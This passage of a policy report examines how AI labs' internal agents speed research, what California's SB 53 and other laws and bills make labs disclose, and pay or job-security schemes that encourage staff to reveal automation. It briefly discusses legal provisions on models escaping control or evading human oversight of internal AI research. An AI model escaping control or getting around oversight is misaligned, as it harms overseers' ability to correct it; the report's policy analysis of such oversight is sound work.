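Where agents crowd out experiments, they make people 23% more productive, but the lab has taken their computing power from the experiments those people want to run. The two effects cancel:

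1.23^0.55 × (70/90)^0.45 = 1

The lab's research is no faster overall, but it would run about 12% faster if the lab bought enough chips to restore the lost experiments.

In the column where problems get harder, agents speed up research by a factor of 1.46, and without them progress would have dropped to about 7 points. An outsider who concluded from the trend that AI made no difference would be badly wrong. A steady index like the one Google DeepMind reported in October would fit any of these columns.

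Outsiders could tell from a detailed account of how the lab uses its computing power whether agents had crowded out experiments. They could not distinguish from it the lab with useless agents from the lab with harder problems, because both divide their computing power the same way. That would require testing what the researchers could do without agents, which only the lab can do.

Bottlenecks can also disappear suddenly. Suppose agents can carry out 30 projects a month, but the lab's leaders have time to choose only 10 worth doing. Progress stays on trend. If an AI system then becomes good enough to choose the projects, the lab could carry out three times as many until it meets the next bottleneck. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final human task like this could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics. An outsider watching for a gradual rise might get no warning.

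### What labs have to disclose

California has the most detailed rules on internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how they review their safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively" in-house, but the law doesn't define "extensively". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads these clauses as a recognition that a model can be dangerous even if only employees use it.

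The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. These summaries are the closest thing in the law to a regular report on what happens inside a lab, but they are exempt from public-records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. From 2027 the office must report each year on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to report on the summaries.

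A company can comply with all of this without estimating its speedup. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI system committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The definition does not cover doubling the pace of research. A speedup figure might appear in a summary if the company itself treats fast research as a possible cause of one of these disasters.

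SB 53 requires a lab to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A lab that keeps a model in-house therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it, however much research the model does. The lab may also black out trade secrets in the documents it publishes. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later recover a figure that the public never saw.

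The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. If a company estimates its speedup at 1.97 and reports it as "less than two", the statement is vague but not false.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so it presumably leaves the same gap on research speed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California usually gives 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements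 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act. The department might use that power to ask for more detail about internal use.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, serious risks. Companies that follow it don't have to report a measure of research speed. The uncertainty Pistillo described over whether the Act applies to models used only internally also extends to the code, which is based on the Act. For models within its scope, the Act requires companies to disclose some information about the computing power used in training, which would help an outsider estimate a lab's resources but not what its agents do with them.

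The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do. The groups overlooked the figures labs have published, but they were right that companies decide how much they voluntarily disclose. Two weeks later, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding," and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported no enforcement mechanism. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,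 reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Employees who could tell

If a lab gave outsiders a misleading figure, its staff might know. SB 53 forbids labs from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the act, and from signing contracts that stop them from reporting. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports each quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in a report.

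If an employee sues and shows that her report probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way even if she had not made the report.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities might qualify, but an engineer who makes training code run faster probably wouldn't. That engineer might know that his lab estimates its speedup at three, after it publicly said the figure was below two. Without the special protections, he would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place and which protects people who report violations of the law.

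A threefold speedup is not illegal, so to be protected he would also need reasonable cause to believe that it posed a specific and substantial danger, or that the lab's statement broke SB 53's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk. Even then, the act protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues inside the company, but not to journalists or outside reviewers such as METR.

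The EU's AI Act extends the protections of the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. An employee who knows only that research has become much faster may have no breach to report.

If a lab has never measured its speedup, a whistleblower on its staff can report only personal impressions, which are prone to the same errors as surveys of researchers.

### What the pending bills would add

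In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three major proposals on advanced AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. As they describe the proposals, none requires a lab to report its research speedup, though the SAFE AI Act comes close to the subject.

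That act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to AI development. CAISI could also set minimum levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

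To enforce a limit on capability growth, CAISI would need to measure how fast models improve. It would not need to know how much of the improvement came from AI, and might not find out. The three labs in the table all improved by 10 points, so all three would have been within a limit of 12. The tripling at all three would have exceeded a limit on inputs, such as the computing power for internal agents, even at the lab where agents did nothing useful.

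Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the requirement applies only at release, it would do little about a model that a lab keeps for its own research. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organizations to verify companies' claims, whereas the SAFE AI Act has the government test models itself.

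*Congress moves at tech pace* traces the original FRONTIER Act, from July, to a broader discussion draft from June called the Great American AI Act. The draft included a confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks from a company's own use of its models. It would also have helped outsiders interpret headcount by requiring employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor, with an estimate of the share of lost jobs due to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Connecticut has passed a simpler version, which makes employers say whether a mass layoff is related to their use of AI. Neither rule would cover a lab that automates research and stops hiring without laying anyone off.

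The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more direct proposal, a frontier AI developer's blueprint that would make CAISI the government's main institution for measuring recursive self-improvement. The blueprint would also write several state laws, including SB 53, into federal law and then bar the states from making their own. CAISI would still have to decide what to measure. If it used only staff numbers, computing power and model scores, it could not tell the same three labs apart.

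The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the government emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, labs might face no limit on capability growth until mid-2028.

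## Pay and job guarantees that encourage disclosure

Even if a law required a lab to report how much AI speeds up its research, the lab would first have to ask its staff how much time AI saves them, and they might lose by telling it. An employer can pay people to disclose this, or promise that they won't lose anything by doing so. Economists have tested both approaches, but in workshops, on tree-planting sites and in university laboratories, so any conclusion about AI researchers is only an inference.

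### Paying cutters to show what a tool can do

The closest field experiment took place among soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe a cutting die they invented, a metal tool that a press drives through sheets of artificial leather. Their die fitted more pentagons onto each sheet than the usual one, reducing total costs by about 1% in an industry with profit margins of around 8%. A typical firm could recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

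In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 firms. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. Of 18 firms that explained why they weren't using it, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling.

The cutters had a good reason, since more than 90% of firms paid them by the piece and gave them nothing for saving material, and the new die slowed them down because they had to place it more carefully. In later tests, cutting a sheet took 27% longer than with the old die. Pentagons take up about a third of a cutter's time, so at an unchanged piece rate his hourly earnings would fall by about 8%. He might have feared a much bigger loss before he had practiced with the die.

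Some cutters therefore misled the owners. One told his boss that the die gave only two to four extra pentagons per sheet, after privately telling the survey team that it gave 10 to 12.

In Atkin and colleagues' model, owners listen to cutters despite their obvious interest because the advice is still worth having. Suppose an owner hears about ten new tools. Six are useless, three make cutting faster, and one, the die, saves material but slows the cutter down. The cutter recommends the three fast tools and rejects the other seven. An owner who follows his advice gets three good tools, avoids six bad ones and misses only the die. A manager who asks her team which AI tools work may be in the same position, with advice that is right about most tools but wrong about those that would leave the team worse off.

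In September 2013, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the first that were still in business. They reminded all of them about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings for each. The die also required a small change to the printing. To collect the full amount, the cutter had to cut 272 pentagons from one sheet within three minutes while the owner watched.

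| | Offered the payment | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15 | 16 |
| Already using the die | 2 | 3 |
| Started using it within six months | 5 | 0 |
| Not using it after six months | 8 | 13 |

The offer raised the share of firms using the die by an estimated 32 percentage points, compared with 19% of the other firms using it. About a year after the payments, the estimated effect was 27 points. With so few firms, one or two different decisions would have changed these figures a lot, but a test designed for small samples also found that the early result was unlikely to be due to chance.

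The payment was small compared with the $413 a month that firms typically saved with the die, but it was a month's pay for a cutter, enough to cover an 8% loss of earnings for about a year. One cutter still turned it down because his boss would not pay him for the extra panels, and said the money was "not worth all the tensions in future." A one-off payment doesn't help much if the worker expects the loss to outlast it.

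The offer came with an explanation for the owner, practice materials and $50 for overheads, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the money. Atkin and colleagues considered whether the payments had only made the die cheaper to adopt. If the known costs had been the only obstacle, most of the firms that held out would have had to face interest rates above 13% a month, but the firms reported rates of 9% to 25% a year.

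The cutters earned the money by demonstrating the die, not by giving an honest opinion of it. The cutter who had misled his boss repeated his claim of two to four extra panels even after the survey team tested him. The owner then told him to cut a sheet on the spot, and he produced 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes. The firm later adopted the die.

An AI lab could pay for demonstrations too. The researcher with the weekly evaluation could run her agent in front of her manager and collect a bonus if she finished within three hours. That would protect the lab from paying for invented savings. However, the experimenters in Sialkot could also time a cutter with the old die, and nobody timed the researcher's ten-hour job. She would have to do it by hand once more to show how much time the agent saves. Repeating the work is reasonable for a weekly job, but not for an experiment that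 nobody will run again.

The timing of an offer may also matter. Atkin and colleagues suspect that the payment would have worked better at firms that had never seen the die, because a cutter who had called it useless for a year could not praise it without revealing that he had misled his employer. Similarly, if an employer waits a year after introducing an AI tool to offer a bonus for sharing discoveries, employees who come forward must also admit that they kept quiet for a year. Offering the bonus on the day the tool is introduced avoids this problem.

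Unlike most AI tools, the die made the cutters' own work slower, and they discouraged their bosses from using it. A worker who hides automation already benefits from an easier job. A payment for disclosing it has to make up for the free time she would lose every week, which could cost much more than a month's pay.

### Bonuses for accurate forecasts

An employer can build the reward for honesty into regular pay instead of paying for one demonstration. Soviet planners tried this from 1971 to stop factories from asking for easy targets. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), explained why the new bonus should, in principle, produce honest forecasts.

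The factory chooses its own forecast and earns *b* for each unit it forecasts. If it produces more than that, it earns a smaller amount, *α*, for each extra unit. If it produces less, it loses a larger amount, *γ*, for each missing unit:

output above forecast: pay = *b* × forecast + *α* × (output − forecast)

output below forecast: pay = *b* × forecast − *γ* × (forecast − output)

Suppose *b* is 2, *α* is 1 and *γ* is 3, and the factory knows it can make 100 units.

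| Forecast | Pay for the forecast | Adjustment for actual output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | +20 | 180 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 120 | 240 | −60 | 180 |

Below 100, each unit added to the forecast earns 2 and gives up 1, so the factory gains by raising it. Above 100, each added unit earns 2 and costs 3. The factory therefore earns the most by forecasting truthfully, as long as *α* < *b* < *γ*. The Soviet rules required *α* to be at least 30% below *b*, and *γ* at least 30% above it.

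A factory that isn't sure what it can produce should pick the forecast that it has a certain chance of reaching:

chance of reaching the forecast = (*γ* − *b*) / (*γ* − *α*)

With the numbers above, that is 1/2, so the factory forecasts an output it is as likely to reach as to miss. If the planner raises *γ* to 5, the chance rises to 3/4 because the factory forecasts more cautiously. Weitzman suggested setting *γ* according to how much damage a shortfall does. For example, a lab that reserves a month of computing power for a team's experiments loses a lot if the team isn't ready, so it should penalize missed forecasts heavily. A factory that dislikes risk will be more cautious still.

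The bonus rewards a person's best guess, which may be wrong. Under this scheme, the programmers in METR's 2025 trial would have lost money by overestimating how much AI would help them, though the loss might have led them to revise their opinion of AI.

The scheme has a worse problem if this year's results set next year's target. In the Soviet version, the planner first proposed a target with a fixed bonus for meeting it, and the factory gained or lost *b* for each unit by which its own forecast differed from the target. Take a factory that can make 100 units, with a target of 80 and a bonus of 160 for meeting it. If the planner makes each year's output the next year's target and leaves the bonus at 160, two years look like this:

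| | Reveals its capacity at once | Waits until the second year |
|---|---|---|
| First-year target | 80 | 80 |
| First-year forecast and output | 100 | 80 |
| First-year pay | 200 | 160 |
| Second-year target | 100 | 80 |
| Second-year forecast and output | 100 | 100 |
| Second-year pay | 160 | 200 |
| Total pay | 360 | 360 |
| Total output | 200 | 180 |

A factory that waits earns the same money for 20 fewer units of work. If the arrangement lasts three years and the factory waits until the last year, it earns the same money for 40 fewer units. Its forecasts are accurate every year because it produces exactly the 80 units it said it would, so an employer that checks forecasts against results would find nothing wrong.

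Weitzman knew that the ratchet effect would survive the reform. He expected it to weaken because planners were supposed to fix targets and bonus rates for five years at a time, but he couldn't tell whether they were doing so. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) began to analyze how a factory would respond if planners adjusted later targets to its past performance. Grigoriadis states in university lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice because planners responded to an ambitious forecast by setting a higher target the next time. The slides are a brief summary for students, not a study of factory records, but the failure they describe is the one we would expect from the arithmetic.

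A lab using such a bonus would need something to count. If it paid a team for each experiment, the team could split one experiment into three. The lab could instead pay for forecasts of working time. Weitzman proposed a similar scheme for government contractors, who would earn the most by giving their best estimate of a project's cost at the start. But a government can audit a contractor's bills. If the researcher forecasts ten hours for her evaluation, works two and reports ten, the manager has no bill that would reveal the difference.

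Paying for saved hours has the same weakness when the rate is low. If the lab pays her $20 for every hour she frees up and she values that hour at $50, she will keep the time and forecast a saving of zero, which will be accurate.

### Laboratory tests of honest budgets

Accounting researchers have tested truth-inducing pay in experiments on budget slack, in which people do a simple task and help set the target that determines their pay. Slack is the amount by which a participant's expected performance exceeds the target they agree to. Someone who expects to finish 50 puzzles but negotiates a target of 40 has a slack of 10.

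In an early experiment, Young (1985) found that people who disliked risk built in more slack. Slack did not differ significantly depending on whether superiors knew what participants were capable of. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) varied both what the superior knew and how participants were paid. Slack was significantly lower under truth-inducing pay than under pay that rewarded low targets when the superior didn't know how well people could perform, but about the same when the superior did know.

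This fits the theory, since a bonus for honesty adds little if the boss already knows the answer. It also suggests that a lab should offer such bonuses for information it can't get from its logs, such as how long a job used to take.

Waller (1988) found that a switch to truth-inducing pay reduced slack among risk-neutral people but not among risk-averse people. Research is riskier than puzzles, because even a good team can't be sure that an experiment will work. A cautious researcher might therefore give a low forecast if falling short would reduce her bonus.

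An employer can also discourage low forecasts without changing anyone's pay formula. In an experiment described in *Using Budgets for Performance Evaluation*, slack disappeared when superiors used people's budgets both to allocate resources and to judge performance. A low budget gave people an easier target but fewer resources. Under this arrangement, they also worked harder and performed better at the task.

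An AI lab could give more computing power to teams that promise more results, and later judge each team against its promise. A team that hid what its agents can do would get an easy target but lose computing power to other teams. This may be the easiest of these schemes for a lab to adopt, because labs already have to divide their computing power. It would mainly draw out information from team leaders, who ask for computing power, and less from a researcher whose agent needs very little of it.

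It could also encourage exaggeration, since a team that wants more computing power now may promise results it can't deliver. The lab would have to hold teams to their promises, which is hard in research because a team can easily find excuses for a failed experiment.

In the same experiment, when budgets did not determine resources, slack also fell if an internal reporting system showed people their coworkers' budgets and performance. A colleague who does similar work may know that an evaluation no longer takes ten hours, even if their manager doesn't. But the participants were strangers in a laboratory. Colleagues who all run agents might protect each other, as the operators in Roy's machine shop did.

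### Promises not to cut the rate

Most of these bonuses depend on the employer's promise not to use the answers against people later. Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, measured the value of such a promise at a company that pays tree planters by the tree, at a higher rate on steep or rocky ground. The manager usually inspects a block of land, sets its rate and keeps that rate until the block is finished.

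For the experiment, the manager told the crew he hadn't had time to inspect two blocks. He said he would pay 16 cents a tree at first, the rate on a similar block the crew had already planted. If average output over the first two or three days was lower than on that block, he would raise the rate, including for trees they had already planted. He had in fact chosen blocks with the same planting conditions, and the planters didn't know they were in an experiment.

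Without a fixed rate, output fell by 19%. It fell by 15% on a block where planters expected to spend five days and by 40% on one where they expected to spend ten. The longer stay gave them more time to benefit from a higher rate. The company then raised the rate to 20 cents on both blocks.

These estimates adjust for the weather, which differed a lot between the periods. The unadjusted drops were 6% on the short block, which could be chance, and 32% on the long one. The crews were also small, with 15 planters on one block and eight on the other. But the planters were doing their normal job for their normal employer, so this is better evidence about workplaces than a laboratory game.

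On the short block, the planters held back mostly on the second day, after they had a chance to talk. This fits Cardella and Depew's finding that the ratchet effect returns when workers can communicate. An employer may therefore have to convince a whole team that it will keep its promise, because workers discuss whether to believe it.

The soccer-ball makers had never formally promised to keep their piece rates, but they rarely changed them. Of 24 firms that gave Atkin and colleagues complete records, ten left their head cutter's rate unchanged for 13 months while prices rose by more than 8%. The material-saving die failed partly because owners didn't raise the rate to make up for the slower work. When asked why they hadn't tied pay to the die, owners most often said that workers would come to expect more such incentives.

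The same rigidity had helped an earlier invention spread. In 1994, firms began to use a die that cut two pentagons at once, which saved time instead of material. All 14 owners who could remember adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 said that their cutters had not resisted. Very few firms changed how they paid people, so the cutters could work faster and keep the extra earnings. They therefore had no reason to hide what the die could do.

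The owners gave these accounts from memory about twenty years later, and their firms differed from Roy's workshop in many other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that people will show their boss a time-saving tool if they expect to keep some of what it saves. Khandelwal, one of the experimenters, similarly said in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that employers who want truthful information about new technology may need to make sure workers share in its benefits.

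Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, is the best-known company to have made the promise explicit. It has long paid factory workers by the piece, with a policy of not cutting a rate just because someone earns a lot at it. The effect of that policy can't be isolated from the company's success, because it also paid large annual bonuses, rated each worker individually and guaranteed jobs, any of which could have made people more productive or more open.

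Lincoln's policy also had an exception that let the company set a new rate when the method of doing a job changed. That is sensible in a factory, where new machinery might double output without extra effort from the worker. But handing a job to an AI agent also changes the method, so a lab that copied the policy word for word would protect researchers who work faster by hand but not those who automate.

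Researchers earn salaries, so a lab would have to promise something about workload instead. It could tell the researcher that she may spend the hours she frees up on projects of her own choice for six months. In the earlier example of a worker who saves ten hours a week and expects to lose half of them to higher targets, she needed $12,450 to speak up. If her manager promised not to add work for the first 26 of the 45 weeks, she would need less than half as much:

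0.5 × $50 × 10 × 19 + $1,200 = $5,950

The employer would get none of her saved hours during those 26 weeks, but it could teach her method to others immediately. It would also know how long the job really takes, which it needs to estimate a speedup. The promise would have to hold even if her manager changed, so it should be in writing and come from someone senior enough to bind her next boss. Even then, staff might doubt it, as some of Amazon's did when the company made a promise about token use.

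### Promises not to cut jobs

A job guarantee removes workers' fear that they will lose their jobs if they disclose automation. Lincoln Electric guaranteed employment to workers who had been with the company for a few years, but they had to accept transfers and shorter weeks when business was slow. That flexibility made the guarantee affordable, and it would suit automation, which usually removes some of a job's tasks before it removes the whole job.

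The effect of a job guarantee depends on what the worker fears. In the example above, the worker would still need $11,250 to speak up, even with a perfect guarantee. An employer that offers only job security may therefore hear from the few people who, like Etherable, have automated most of their work, but not from the many who save a few hours a week. That could still be worthwhile if those few account for most of the hidden time.

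Researchers may doubt a job guarantee from a lab that tells customers its agents can do a researcher's work. The lab could offer a year's severance pay to anyone who discloses that they have automated their work and whose job is eliminated within two years. Staff would not have to trust the lab's staffing forecast, because the lab would owe them severance if the forecast was wrong.

### Competition and rotation

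Competition can encourage disclosure without a promise, as it did in the laboratory game by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval. When firms compete for workers, one that punishes good performance with harsher terms will lose people to its rivals. Someone who pretends to be slow may not get a job if other workers are competing for it.

This remedy depends on what the worker is hiding. Bellemare and Shearer list an outside market for experienced workers among the possible cures when the employer doesn't know how able a worker is. When the employer doesn't know how hard the job is, they point to moving workers between jobs. A talented worker can take her ability to a rival employer, but a planter who knows that a block of land is easy to plant can't take the land with her.

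Hidden automation can involve secrets about a worker's skill and secrets about the job. A researcher who is unusually good with agents has a skill that other labs would pay for, so she has a reason to advertise it. But if an evaluation she runs has become easy for anyone with the right script, the secret is about the job. Offers from other labs then do little to protect her, because her employer could learn about the script and still give her the extra work.

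Moving her to another team would weaken the link between what she reveals and what she has to do next. If she knows she will hand over the evaluation in March, she has little reason in February to pretend that it takes ten hours. Bellemare and Shearer found that planters held back less on the block they would leave sooner, which offers some support for this, but the two blocks also differed in crew size and weather.

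Rotation might discourage staff from automating their work, a drawback that the tree planting example doesn't show. Etherable took about a year to automate the job and would hardly have bothered if someone else had been due to take it over. A lab that moves people every few months would learn more about existing automation, but its staff might create less of it.

### Paying for the method

A lab might care less about the eight hours a researcher saved than about the script that saved them, because her colleagues could use it too. Germany's Employee Inventions Act has dealt with a similar problem since 1957. It requires employees to report inventions that arise from their work, and an employer that takes over the rights must pay the inventor a reasonable amount on top of salary. Under official guidelines, the payment is the value of the invention multiplied by the employee's share in it, which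 is smaller for people whose job is to invent.

The German law requires employees to report inventions and entitles them to payment, so their reward doesn't depend on the employer's generosity. Its effect on disclosure is hard to measure because it covers employers nationwide and Germany differs from other countries in many other ways. The law also applies mainly to inventions that could qualify for a patent or a similar registered right. A set of prompts or a script that cleans up test results would rarely qualify.

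An employer could adopt the formula without the patent test. Suppose a researcher shares a script that saves her colleagues 1,000 hours in a year. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $50,000, and a 15% share would pay her $7,500. This is more than the $6,000 the hoarder in the earlier example stood to lose by helping a rival for promotion, but less than the $12,450 needed to persuade the worker who feared higher targets. To earn that much, she would need to save her colleagues 1,660 hours, or about four hours a week for each of nine people over 46 weeks.

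Payment by use gives people a reason to explain their methods well, since a script that nobody else can run earns nothing. But the lab would again have to measure the hours saved. Logs can count how often colleagues run the script, but colleagues could run it needlessly to earn a friend money, just as staff ran agents overnight to climb a leaderboard. The lab could limit this by timing a few colleagues on the job with and without the script and basing payment on the time saved.

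This timing would also let a lab test whether rewards work. It could offer randomly chosen teams payment for shared methods and a written promise about workload, and change nothing for the other teams. It should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because people who sit together would soon hear about the offer. It should also measure how much time the shared methods save when someone else uses them, because counting disclosures could make the payment look successful even if people had invented the savings.

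## Reporting rules and protection for people who report

An employer that doesn't want to pay for disclosure can require it. Many scientific journals require authors to say in their papers whether they used AI. These rules also provide direct evidence of how visible AI-assisted research is, because anyone can compare what authors declare with the signs of AI in their text. US aviation instead makes reporting voluntary and protects people who report their own mistakes.

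### What authors declare

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. About 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of these policies allowed AI but required authors to disclose it. Yet of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) contained a statement that AI had helped with the writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but about 40 papers still had statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it.

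The policies seem to have made little difference. Signs of AI use grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. Two-thirds of the 76 declarations came from journals with a policy, which is roughly what you would expect if policies had no effect. But 76 is a small number, and He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some authors may have submitted papers before the policy existed.

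They may also have missed many declarations, because most of their copies came from open-access sources. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, also sampled subscription articles and found declarations in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025. The rate was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration, and 1.3% at all other publishers combined. Asking for a separate declaration may therefore produce several times as many, though Elsevier's authors could differ in other ways.

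Most AI use goes undeclared even when disclosure is required. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts disclosed AI use, whereas 28% to 76% of researchers say in surveys that they use it. The American Association for Cancer Research also requires disclosure, but fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

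### Estimating AI use from the text

To estimate how many silent authors used AI, researchers look for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. One example in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) is "these." The word appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from its slow rise before ChatGPT.

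Let *h* be the share of abstracts that would contain the word without AI, *m* the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it, and *q* the share of all abstracts that contain it. The share of abstracts that had help from AI is then

(*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

The answer would be 0.17/0.67, or 25%, if every AI-assisted abstract contained "these," and 0.17/0.27, or 63%, if only 60% of them did. Nobody can observe this share, *m*, so a single word gives only a minimum. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a large set. Almost every AI-assisted paper should contain one, which puts *m* close to 1. They estimated that by December 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help.

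The weakest part of the calculation is *h*, because nobody can observe how people would have written if ChatGPT had never existed. Some authors may have picked up words that AI uses often from reading them, while others avoid them. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, estimate that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 had AI help if the use of these words would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020, and about 80% if it would have stopped growing.

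Longer papers can also inflate the estimate. Saad and Ting applied Holzwarth and colleagues' method to full astronomy papers and found that 47% seemed to have AI help. But when they repeated it with neutral words such as "galaxy" and "measured," which should have given zero, they got 51%. Papers had grown longer over the decade, so almost any word had become more likely to appear at least once. The 89% for biomedical papers may therefore be too high. However, Holzwarth and colleagues also tested random 255-word passages, where paper length can't have this effect, and still estimated AI help in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

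The telltale words also change. "Delve" became less common in astronomy papers after mid-2024, once people had learned to associate it with AI. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted papers used such words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026. Ignoring this decline would make AI use look lower than it is. To track the change, they measured the words in 392 papers whose authors had declared AI use, and assumed that undeclared AI-assisted papers used them at the same rate. If declared papers contain twice as many of these words as undeclared AI-assisted papers, the 2025 estimate rises by 22 percentage points.

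Software that judges one paper at a time, by contrast, may miss AI use more often than it raises false alarms. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on submissions to ten cancer journals. It flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024 but only 0.22% of those written before ChatGPT, so false alarms were rare. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 11.2% of papers in one medical journal as of March 2025, but it caught only 40% of the papers whose authors had declared AI use. If it missed the same share of undeclared use and raised no false alarms, the true share of papers with AI-generated text would be 28%.

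None of these errors is large enough to close the gap. Only 0.81% of astronomy papers declared AI use in 2025, while the lowest estimate of actual use that Saad and Ting obtained from any set of assumptions was 36%. Even at that rate, about 44 papers had AI help for each one that declared it.

### What the declarations leave out

AI researchers declare using AI far more often than other scientists do. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found declarations in 64% of papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, and EMNLP's submission checklist includes a question about it. AI researchers may also see less shame in using AI.

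However, they mostly declare help with writing. Of the ICLR declarations, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and only 16.1% mentioned creating or editing code, so about one submission in ten declared AI help with code, probably far below the true share. Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose different uses of AI, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Proposing new hypotheses scored 3.54 and code 2.96, while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Authors declared editing most often even though these scientists considered it less necessary to disclose, perhaps because it is both the most common use and the most respectable.

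Some declarations may give no information about the paper they appear in. An identical statement appeared in 95 ICLR submissions by different authors. It included an assurance that AI had played no part in the ideas or the experiments, and an AI detector classified the statement itself as AI-written.

Estimates based on a paper's text can't fill this gap. If an agent designs and runs an experiment but the researcher writes the paper herself, the wording will look human. But a paper may count as AI-assisted if AI only corrected the grammar of one section. So the declarations and word counts don't show how much of the research AI did or how much time it saved.

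ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now requires a section in which authors say whether AI helped to propose hypotheses, design experiments, implement methods or interpret results. Authors could still leave things out, and they don't have to say how long the work took.

Conferences have also started to penalize authors who don't disclose their use of AI. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) said it would reject papers whose authors had used AI extensively without disclosing it, but only if an organizer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. NeurIPS (2026), another leading AI conference, went further in its track for position papers, where authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. It rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%. In most cases, a detector had flagged at least 80% of the text. For 22 papers, the organizers lowered the threshold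 to 50% because the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

This gives authors a reason not to lie, but an author whose paper was largely written by AI would have had to admit to a violation to tell the truth.

### How aviation protects people who report

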